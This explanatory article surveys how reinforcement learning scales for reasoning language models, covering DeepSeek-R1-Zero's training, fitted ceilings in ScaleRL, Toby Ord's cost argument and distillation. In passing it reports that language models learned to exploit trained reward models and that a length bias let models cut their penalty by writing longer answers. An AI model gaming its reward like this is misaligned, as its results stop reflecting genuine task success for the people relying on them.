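DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek then trained it to reason on about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

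DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human example solutions. The rule-based reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek used no trained reward models for these tasks because language models had learned to exploit them and because retraining them takes more compute.

The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. It used 512 graphics processors for around 198 hours, and DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the cost of the base model as roughly $6 million, so the reinforcement learning cost about 3% as much as the base model.

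During training, pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised accuracy to 86.7%. Gains were largest on hard problems. On MATH, which has five difficulty levels, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

Memorised exam questions are unlikely to explain much of this. DeepSeek removed from the training data any text that matched its test questions, though it admits that paraphrases could have remained. A better check is China's national high-school mathematics olympiad for 2024, which took place after the base model's training data ended. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, which the company had trained from the same base model by more conventional methods, scored 43.2%.

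R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward was based on length. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning to spend more time thinking. In the supplement, DeepSeek counts words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and finds five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. Part of this increase reflects longer answers, because the figures are counts, not rates.

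Liu and colleagues suggest that answers grew longer because of a bias in GRPO. The formula averages over the tokens of each answer, which spreads the penalty for a wrong answer across its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens gets, so the model can reduce the penalty per token by writing longer answers. When Liu and colleagues removed this averaging and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy held up. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this repair and several later ones. It is uncertain how far the bias affected R1-Zero, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and shows no division by length. The bias also could not explain the rise in accuracy.

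The clearest evidence that R1-Zero made use of longer answers comes from step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the cap on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both accuracy and answer length jumped. An answer that reaches the cap breaks off before giving its result, and *DAPO* notes that the usual practice is to penalise such answers even if the reasoning is sound. Raising the cap probably turned some of these failures into successes straight away, and allowed training to reward longer reasoning from then on. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% therefore came both from learning and from letting the model use more compute on each answer.

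### What DeepSeek specified and what it left open

DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. It argued that people's written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them, so a model that imitates them does not learn that process. Imitation may also limit a model to the level of its examples and keep it from finding better, less human ways to reach an answer. R1-Zero succeeded without such examples, but the comparison with R1 does not settle whether they would have held it back.

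DeepSeek's reasons for its choice are very close to Sutton's, and much of the result also fits his argument. R1-Zero learned to try several approaches, go back over its work and write at length without being told to. It sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. R1 used "I" often and had a more personal style, which came from examples that human annotators had helped to rewrite. DeepSeek attributes that style to its own engineering.

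People did specify the form of the answer, through the instructions and the format reward, but the format reward probably wasn't essential. Hu and colleagues gave a similar instruction but rewarded only correct answers, and their base model soon adopted the format anyway, because their program read the answer from inside the tags and gave no reward if it found none there.

The answer checker is a more important human contribution. In Go, the rules determine who has won any game, including games that no person has ever played. R1-Zero's mathematics checker could only compare a result with an answer already in the collection, so the model was finding ways to reach answers that people already had. Code checkers are closer to the rules of a game, since tests can pass a program unlike any that a person has written, but someone still has to write or generate the tests. Both kinds of checker build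 in knowledge of what counts as success, but not of how to achieve it, much as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero.

Self-play also gives a program an opponent of its own strength throughout training, an advantage R1-Zero lacked. The program therefore wins about half its games, the rate at which the contrast between success and failure is greatest. But a fixed set of problems gets easier as the model improves. *DAPO* found that the number of questions the model answered correctly on every attempt kept rising during training, so the training method had to discard those questions and sample others to fill each batch. Additional compute therefore teaches the model less and less unless people or programs keep supplying harder problems with checkable answers.

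## What more reinforcement-learning compute buys

Khatri and colleagues measured how quickly the returns to training shrink, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). They started from an algorithm close to GRPO, tested changes to it one at a time, and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then used 100,000 GPU-hours on a single run.

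### A curve that levels off

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which the team first trained to imitate written-out reasoning. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 52,000 mathematics problems, adding compute by making more passes through the same problems. After every 100 steps, they tested the model on another 1,000 problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. The method, model and problems stayed the same within a run while compute grew, so each run comes close to a fair test of Sutton's claim.

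The S-shaped curve with ceiling A, midpoint C_mid and steepness B fits the results. At compute C, it puts the share of the total gain that the model has made at

1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Most of the team's fitted values of B lie near 2. With B = 2, the model has made half of its total gain at the midpoint, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Going from four times the midpoint to ten times takes two and a half times as much compute and adds about 5% of the total gain.

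For the longest run, the team fitted the curve to results up to 50,000 GPU-hours. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, a steepness of 1.7 and a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours. When they continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, the new results stayed close to the curve. The same procedure worked for Scout, a much larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family, where a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000.

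The longest run tested the fitted S-curve less severely than its size suggests. According to the curve, the model had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, a difference of at most three percentage points in accuracy. The curve correctly predicted this small improvement, but other curves did worse. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, put the ceiling at 100% when the team fitted it to results from 1,500 GPU-hours onwards, and at 74% when they started from 5,000. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times.

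Khatri and colleagues also repeated a smaller run three times. The fitted ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points either way, so they treat differences under two points as noise. Their procedure searched only for ceilings between 45% and 80%, so it could not have shown that there was no ceiling, although the fitted ceilings they list for their large runs fall well inside that range.

### What moves the ceiling

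In the early experiments, some changes to the recipe seemed to change the ceiling a lot. Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. The ceiling also depended on the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into changes in the model, and was much higher with a loss called CISPO than with DAPO's. CISPO keeps tokens that clipping would drop from the update and limits their weight instead. With DAPO's loss, changing the clipping limit also changed the ceiling. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the step that Liu and colleagues recommended dropping, made hardly any difference.

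The team then assembled ScaleRL and undid one choice at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the differences in ceiling fell within the two-point margin. Going back to DAPO's loss lowered the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling. Removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though Scout did better with the fix.

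These results are compatible if several parts of the recipe protect against the same failure. Khatri and colleagues explain that the precision fix helps GRPO and DAPO most because it reduces numerical errors that destabilise them. A more stable loss benefits less from the fix. On this explanation, instability held the training run to 52%, and the model could have learned more.

The early ceiling estimates are also less certain than the later ones. Most of the first comparisons lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, partly because the baseline became unstable after that, with more than a tenth of its answers exceeding the length limit. According to its fitted curve, ScaleRL had made only about 70% of its gain by 4,000 GPU-hours. A run that stops there shows little of the plateau needed to estimate the ceiling, so a recipe that improves slowly can appear to have a low ceiling.

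The training recipe determined how much compute a run could use before it broke down, and several good recipes reached nearly the same final performance. Sutton would expect roughly this of general methods, except that performance levelled off at a ceiling.

Larger models, longer answers and larger batches raised the performance ceiling even with ScaleRL, and all three require more compute. The last column is calculated from the fitted numbers.

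| Version of ScaleRL | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness B | Ceiling | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61% | 8,000 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens, up from 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% | 36,000 |
| Batch size of 2,048, up from 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | 40,000 |
| Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71% | 16,000 |

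Longer answers raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the run needed about four and a half times as much compute to reach 90% of its gain. Scout, the larger model, appears to make the best use of compute. It overtook the smaller model with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute, though that comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain Scout.

The runs with longer answers and larger batches are the clearest reason Khatri and colleagues invoke the bitter lesson. Short answers and small batches score better at small budgets but worse at large ones, so a developer who chose between the settings using only small runs would choose wrongly.

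A ceiling of 61% is less consistent with Sutton's claim that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily". About 25,000 GPU-hours would bring the standard version to within a percentage point of its ceiling. If the fitted curve is right, the model would still fail 39% of its attempts however much compute was added. Some of the problems may be faulty and therefore unsolvable, but Scout's higher ceiling means that at least six of those 39 points came from the limits of the smaller model's training.

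The 61% ceiling applies to one model, one problem set and one limit on answer length, and the table shows it rising when some of these grow. But the evidence covers only two or three sizes of each, and a larger model has to be pretrained first. People also have to supply more problems or find a way to generate them. The experiments support the idea that more compute keeps improving results if a developer can enlarge the whole system, but count against the idea that running the learning algorithm for longer is enough.

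### Other curves

Other teams have fitted different equations, and these disagree about whether a ceiling exists at all. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on over 50,000 mathematics problems. They found that the share of wrong answers, L, falls with compute as

log L = −k log C + E

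where k is the rate of learning and E is a constant for each model. Results from models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion-parameter model well, and the same equation fitted a second family of models. Larger models had higher values of k, but the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters.

Under this equation, enough compute can bring errors arbitrarily close to zero. It has the same form as the power law with a 100% ceiling that Khatri and colleagues obtained from their longest run and rejected. Tan and colleagues' best models got about 59% of the test problems right, so their data are too far from near-perfect accuracy to test that prediction seriously.

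*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added about the same amount to the scores of small chess models. The researchers used chess because they could repeat the whole of training with little compute. They pretrained the models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. Shen and colleagues derive the steady gain from the S-curve, whose middle is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. They add that the ceiling can't be determined from short runs.

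They also found that pretraining affects how much models gain from reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games started higher and gained more from each tenfold increase, and a model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. Some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning is therefore due to the compute the developer used earlier for pretraining.

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the S-curve with the straight line in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen (14 billion parameters) and Gemma (12 billion) models with GRPO for 200 steps, using 8,192 answers per step. In their theory, training changes how likely a model is to use each approach to a problem, and the S-curve and the straight line are both approximations that hold for part of that process. How well a fit to early results predicted later ones depended on the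 mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

The three equations may therefore describe different parts of the same S-curve. The curve is almost straight near its midpoint, so researchers who have data only from there can fit a line with no ceiling. Khatri and colleagues show that far beyond the midpoint, the curve becomes a power law that approaches the ceiling A. A ceiling is more believable on present evidence because it comes from the runs that went furthest into the flat part, but those runs also trained repeatedly on one set of problems.

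Scaling curves measured on mathematics also don't describe reasoning in general. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that training Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems changed their scores in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects. Tan and colleagues saw only marginal gains in programming and science, and their larger models became worse at logic puzzles. The method is general in that developers can apply it to many subjects, but each subject may need its own problems and compute.

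Fresh problems might remove the ceiling, but *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) again obtains a finite one when it fits an S-curve to the cumulative share of problems that a model has solved through self-play. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. This stability shows that the estimate is consistent, but not that the limit is real, because an S-curve has a ceiling by construction.

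*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing unlimited improvement, although its experiments trained agents to play two video games and used no language models. Software generates the levels of both games, so an agent does not have to repeat a small fixed set. The team also replaced the score with an Elo rating, which is used to rank chess players and, unlike an exam score, has no maximum. Two agents play the same levels, the agent with the higher score wins each level, and the ratings are calculated from the results.

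Ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in one game and 224 in the other. At that rate, an agent with ten times its opponent's compute wins about four times in five. When the team tested this trend at a hundred times the compute used to fit it, the agents improved, but their ratings were about 80 points below the prediction in both games. The shortfall could mean that the gains were starting to level off or that the settings for such a large run were slightly wrong.

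Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law covers every task. In one game, a smaller model briefly overtook a larger one as the compute budget grew, apparently because the agents stopped fighting enemies once they had learned a more rewarding skill. The smaller model could reuse its capacity for the new skill, and it trained on more gameplay for the same compute.

### Where to spend the next GPU-hour

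The developer's choices about how to use compute can change the curve as well. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on this question in a study from March 2026. They measured compute as the number of answers that a model writes during training:

C = problems per step × answers per problem × number of steps

On a set of fairly easy problems, the best number of answers per problem rose with the compute budget until it reached 512. Groups of up to 2,048 answers did no better. On hard problems the best number levelled off sooner, because most of a large group's compute goes to problems the model still cannot solve. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number on the easy set fell from 512 to 256. The team concludes that a limit of this kind is to be expected when the model and the problems stay fixed, which agrees with Khatri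 and colleagues' account of the ceiling.

The two teams differ on how much the number of answers per problem matters. Khatri and colleagues varied it from 8 to 32, kept the total batch the same, and found almost no effect. Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested a far wider range and found clear gains from increasing it. On their easy set, changing the number of answers per problem moved the score by 9.2%, while changing the number of problems per step moved it by 1.9%. On the hard set, the effects were closer, at 3.1% and 2.2%.

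In these experiments, each group size produced its own S-curve. Runs with small groups improved quickly and levelled off early, while runs with larger groups started slowly and kept improving for longer. The best result at each compute budget lies on the upper edge of these curves, which keeps rising after any single curve has flattened. A developer who keeps changing the settings as compute grows can therefore see long, gradual improvement, whereas a run with fixed settings would improve steeply for a short time.

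Grading also takes compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes grading in the budget because a trained model that scores intermediate steps gives more information than a check of the final answer but takes more compute to run. Counting only answers leaves out this compute.

### The laboratories' spending

Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford reproduces a chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. The chart suggests that xAI had by then used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point.

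Firm figures are scarce because developers treat them as confidential. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into extending reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming. Even an accurate total for 2026 would therefore not show how far a developer had scaled training on any one kind of task.

The first increases in reinforcement-learning compute add little to the total cost of training. If reinforcement learning for o1 added 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase would raise the total from 1.01 times the cost of pretraining to 1.1 times. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 times the cost of pretraining to 11 times, making training five and a half times as expensive. Ord estimates that leading developers had raised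 reinforcement-learning compute about a millionfold by November 2025 while no more than doubling the cost of training.

That increase came mostly from giving reinforcement learning, which had received almost no compute, a larger share of what was available. Sutton's argument depends on computation becoming cheaper, which happens much more slowly. Developers can increase compute faster than falling prices alone allow by spending more, and they have done so, but they can raise reinforcement learning from a negligible share to a large one only once.

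### Ord's calculation

Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses compute far less efficiently than longer thinking does. He starts with the two charts from the launch of o1, each covering roughly a hundredfold range of compute. More thinking raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord describes the slope for reinforcement learning as almost exactly half the slope for thinking, so a gain that takes a hundredfold increase in thinking would take a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart, which follows the training of o1 and then o3, shows a similar slope for reinforcement learning.

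Ord's own readings give somewhat smaller numbers:

| Chart | Accuracy | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, thinking | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 | 4,300 times |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 | 7,400 times |

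Ten thousand is a reasonable round estimate for this range, but it depends heavily on the slope. At 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, the estimate would be 1,000. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because both reinforcement-learning charts rise about half as steeply as the chart for thinking.

Ord then extends the estimate to an improvement as large as that between successive GPT models up to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier estimates, one of them from work on board games, put the equivalent increase in thinking at about 1,000 times. Doubling the exponent again gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which Ord considers out of reach. With the slope of 16.5 points from the first chart, the same calculation gives a little under 300,000. That would still be far too expensive, but the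 calculation is a weak basis for a forecast because a small difference in one slope changes the result so much.

Epoch AI objects that the slopes come from a few points on charts without numbered axes. Ord's later version partly addresses this by using a copy of the o1 charts that marks relative compute, but it has no more points. Epoch AI also objects that the slope depends on the algorithm. ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's in the same experiments, although these used much less compute than OpenAI did. If OpenAI doubled its own slope, Ord's ten-thousandfold increase in compute would shrink to a hundredfold increase.

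The difference between OpenAI's chart and ScaleRL is far larger than a factor of two. Under the S-curve, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, which is about 4.2 times with ScaleRL's steepness of B = 1.92. On Ord's line, a similar climb in accuracy takes thousands of times as much. The tests and models differ, so neither number corrects the other. But a single run on fixed problems, which climbs fast and then stops, probably differs in kind from several years of development in which a company can keep enlarging its problem sets, batches and answers. OpenAI's long, shallow line could be the upper edge of many short, steep curves. If so, Ord's figure measures the compute needed for the whole programme of improvement, and it would be a mistake to apply it to extra training of one model.

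Ord had suggested a cause for the shallow slope. Reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does, because a long answer may earn only one mark. In the replies to *How well does RL scale?*, a forum copy of the essay, a commenter pointed out that a constant handicap moves a curve to the right without making it shallower. Ord accepted this, and the two worked out an explanation that does change the slope. R1-Zero's answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, s. The cost of each step therefore grew with s, and the total cost with s²:

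C ∝ s², so log s = ½ log C

A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length. Ord warned that this rests on some large assumptions. Controlling the length of answers during training might help, and ScaleRL's cap on length may be one reason for its steeper curve. But ScaleRL's ceiling was lower with the shorter limit.

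Another commenter questioned whether the two kinds of compute are interchangeable. Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning as its purely pretrained version. Ord's exchange rate seems to imply that the pretrained version could match it by thinking a hundred times longer, which the commenter doubted. Reinforcement learning may raise the level at which further thinking stops helping. Epoch AI similarly holds that it lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of thinking. Ord replied that most of the benefit still comes from making longer chains of thought productive, so developers pay once for the training and again each time someone uses the model. Epoch AI agrees with much of that, but expects the cost of using a model at a given level of performance to fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year.

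In October 2025 Ord expected cheap growth in reinforcement-learning compute to end after one more tenfold increase, and the November version allowed for one or two. This forecast is about cost. On Ord's numbers, each further tenfold increase would still add about 15 points on a test like the AIME until scores neared the top, and these increases would come as fast as budgets and chips allowed. One commenter estimated that training compute had been growing about twelvefold and spending sixfold every two years, and expected this growth to slow. That would slow progress from reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't contradict Sutton's claim, which doesn't specify how soon progress should come.

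The comparison with pretraining is the most doubtful part of Ord's case. If reinforcement learning scaled so much worse, developers with growing budgets should eventually give it a smaller share. But in chess experiments with a 20-million-parameter model, Shen and colleagues found that the best share rose from 5% of total compute to 32% as the budget increased. Their fitted law, which also lets model size vary, shows the same trend. These are tiny models playing one game, but the researchers measured the trade-off directly, while Ord had to infer it from a chain of estimates about different systems.

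## Which ingredients the method needed, and why it worked only in 2024

The first published success of the method used very little compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run took about 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. R1-Zero solved about twice as many 2024 AIME problems as DeepSeek-V3 (77.9% against 39.2%), although the two models share all their pretraining. An extra 3.75% could not have made that difference if the amount of training compute explained nearly everything, so this result is the best evidence that the training recipe also mattered.

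The comparison overstates the new method's benefit in one way and understates it in another. R1-Zero writes much longer answers, so part of its lead comes from inference-time compute. But Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had partly trained V3 to imitate an early version of R1 that was built on an older model, so V3 already had some of the benefit.

Defenders of the compute reading can reply that 3.75% is small only because the pretraining was so large. That ratio implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining, or 96% of the total for R1-Zero. A developer with the full recipe but only 100,000 GPU-hours in total would have to use most of them to pretrain a far weaker base model. That model might solve so few competition problems that most groups of answers would give no training signal.

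The reply explains why the recipe needed the compute, but V3 used the same 2.7 million GPU-hours without the recipe and got half the score. The amount of compute a step uses also doesn't measure its importance. When two ingredients are both necessary, the one added last tends to get the credit, as in the two-by-two thought experiment.

The argument that reinforcement learning needs little compute also applies only to the first reasoning models. Nathan Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining on balance, much of it to generate answers. For example, the company Reflection pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 chips for less than four weeks and ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks, so reinforcement learning used at least 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining.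 According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI also concentrated on training after pretraining for GPT-5, with a smaller model and less total training compute than for GPT-4.5.

### The gain in units of pretraining compute

Epoch AI estimated that the early jump was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Its researchers took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-curve relating pretraining compute to test score. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the model it was probably built from. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1's score corresponded to about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, 3.7, the estimated multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with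 a central value of about 10.

If reasoning training added at most 20% to the compute and had the effect of adding 900%, it was at least 45 times as efficient as more pretraining. But that figure includes the gain from longer thinking. Epoch AI separated the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and found that each contributed about half. Since the effects multiply, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2 in a tenfold gain. Training alone would then have had the effect of adding about 220% to pretraining compute, making it at least about 11 times as efficient.

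Even that factor isn't all due to training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking still writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Epoch AI also had to guess that the newer Claude was its predecessor with reasoning training added. The gain depends on the task. About 10% of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and models gained little at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

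A factor of ten is large but not extraordinary compared with the field's growth in compute. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times more compute than the one before, so the new recipe was equivalent to about half a generation on these tests.

### What earlier attempts lacked

Lambert points out in *Lecture 5* that the main ideas are older than o1. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. The language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. This improved the answers, but the verifier's judgments were not used to train the model that wrote them, so the model did not improve and had to generate a full set of samples again for the next problem. In Sutton's terms, the method added search, but the only learning it added was in the verifier.

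STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, did train the model that wrote the solutions. The model wrote chains of thought, and the researchers trained it to imitate those that led to correct answers, then repeated the cycle with the improved model. This is already learning from checkable answers, and it resembles R1-Zero's training in most respects.

The clearest difference is that STaR discards wrong answers, while GRPO learns from them. If 15 answers in a group of 16 are right, GRPO gives the wrong one the most weight and trains the model to avoid it. STaR would discard that answer and train only on the other 15, which the model could already produce.

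That difference probably matters less than the weakness of the models available at the time. Both teams used base models of GPT-3's generation, whose solutions were a few lines long. STaR's central step, sampling answers and imitating the correct ones, was already sound in 2022, and it worked well when DeepSeek later used it in training R1 from a stronger base model.

### Model size and pretraining data

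DeepSeek's failed experiments are the best evidence on what a base model needs. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve either model's performance on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and made no use of the extra length. The same approach then worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the base model's capacity and advised other researchers to use large models.

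Another of DeepSeek's experiments fits that conclusion poorly. Qwen2-Math-7B is a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba pretrained on mathematics and released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME. The version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9%, and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. On the 2025 exam, which did not exist when the base model came out, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 18.1% and the instruction-tuned version scored 4.6%.

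So 7 billion parameters were too few in one case and enough in another. DeepSeek does not say what its own small models were pretrained on, but specialised pretraining is the obvious difference. A model pretrained on a lot of mathematics gets more competition problems right by luck at the start, and reinforcement learning needs those early successes. DeepSeek did not publish the base model's score before reinforcement learning, so the 14-point difference between the two versions only compares one kind of further training with another.

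Xiaomi's MiMo supports the same explanation. Lambert writes that this 7-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and programming after reinforcement learning, and that the share of mathematics and code in its pretraining data limited how much reinforcement learning could improve it.

MiMo has about 1% as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3-Base, but its pretraining took about a third as much compute. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens multiplied by the number of parameters the model uses for each token. MiMo uses all 7 billion of its parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. MiMo's success therefore shows that the method does not need a large model, but it may still need a lot of pretraining.

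Reinforcement learning needs little pretraining to work on easy problems. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Cobbe's team published in 2021, from about 2% to about 18%. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on 3,700 times as many tokens. The ability a base model needs therefore depends on the problems it will practise on. It has to solve them occasionally, so a model far too weak for the AIME can be ready for school arithmetic.

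Bansal and colleagues found that, on harder problems, choosing suitable pretraining data helped reinforcement learning more than enlarging the model did. This agrees with the results for Qwen2-Math-7B, and it means that some of the improvement that seems to come from more compute comes from the choice of pretraining text.

DeepSeek says in its supplement that it pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of step-by-step reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the method needs a model that already guesses decently, which V3-Base did.

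DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B partly to answer this doubt. The model was released before o1, so it cannot have learned from the output of reasoning models. Its training data may still include ordinary worked solutions by GPT-4 and similar models. The experiment therefore rules out copying of long chains of thought, but not the broader possibility that the model learned from other models' output.

### Imitating a stronger model

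Small models can do far better if they do not have to discover the reasoning themselves. DeepSeek used a procedure called distillation, in which it trained several small models to imitate about 800,000 samples it had prepared with R1 and gave them no reinforcement learning. The table compares these models with the two Qwen models that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

| Base model | Further training | 2024 AIME, pass@1 |
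|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Imitation of R1 | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Imitation of R1 | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation of R1 | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Imitation of R1 | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation of R1 | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Imitation of R1 | 70.0% |

The two models in the Qwen2.5-32B rows started from the same base model, and the one trained by imitation scored 25.6 points higher. It also scored higher on every other test DeepSeek reports for the pair, including science questions (62.1% against 55.0%) and programming (57.2% against 40.2%). Imitation took much less computation too. The 800,000 samples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, which each model went through two or three times. Reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model ran for more than 10,000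 steps of 512 answers, so the model had to write over 5 million answers, each up to 32,768 tokens long.

These results change the interpretation of DeepSeek's early failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model about the same size as the smaller one that failed, scores 50.4% after learning to imitate R1's solutions. A model of that size can evidently carry out long reasoning, so "capacity" is a misleading name for what the small models lacked. They could not find that reasoning by trial and error, starting from answers that were almost always wrong.

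Larger models still tend to do better. Among the Qwen models trained to imitate R1, accuracy rises from 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% at 32 billion, although most of the gain comes by 14 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama does slightly worse than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Pretraining data seems to matter less for imitation than for reinforcement learning, since Llama-3.1-8B scores only five points below a Qwen model specialised in mathematics.

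Distillation depends on the compute used to train the larger model as well as the student. The student trains on samples that exist because DeepSeek had already run reinforcement learning on a 671-billion-parameter model, and it learns from them part of what that model discovered. Counting only the student's training therefore makes the recipe seem to matter more than compute. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that progress beyond existing models may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

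### The full DeepSeek-R1 pipeline

R1, the model that supplied those samples, had a much more elaborate training than R1-Zero. It went through four stages:

1. **Example solutions.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base to imitate them.
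2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** The model practised on problems with checkable answers, with the added reward for keeping to one language.
3. **Supervised samples.** The model from the second stage wrote several answers to each of a larger set of questions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 samples on other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained a fresh copy of V3-Base on the whole collection.
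4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** The last stage added questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, which trained reward models scored.

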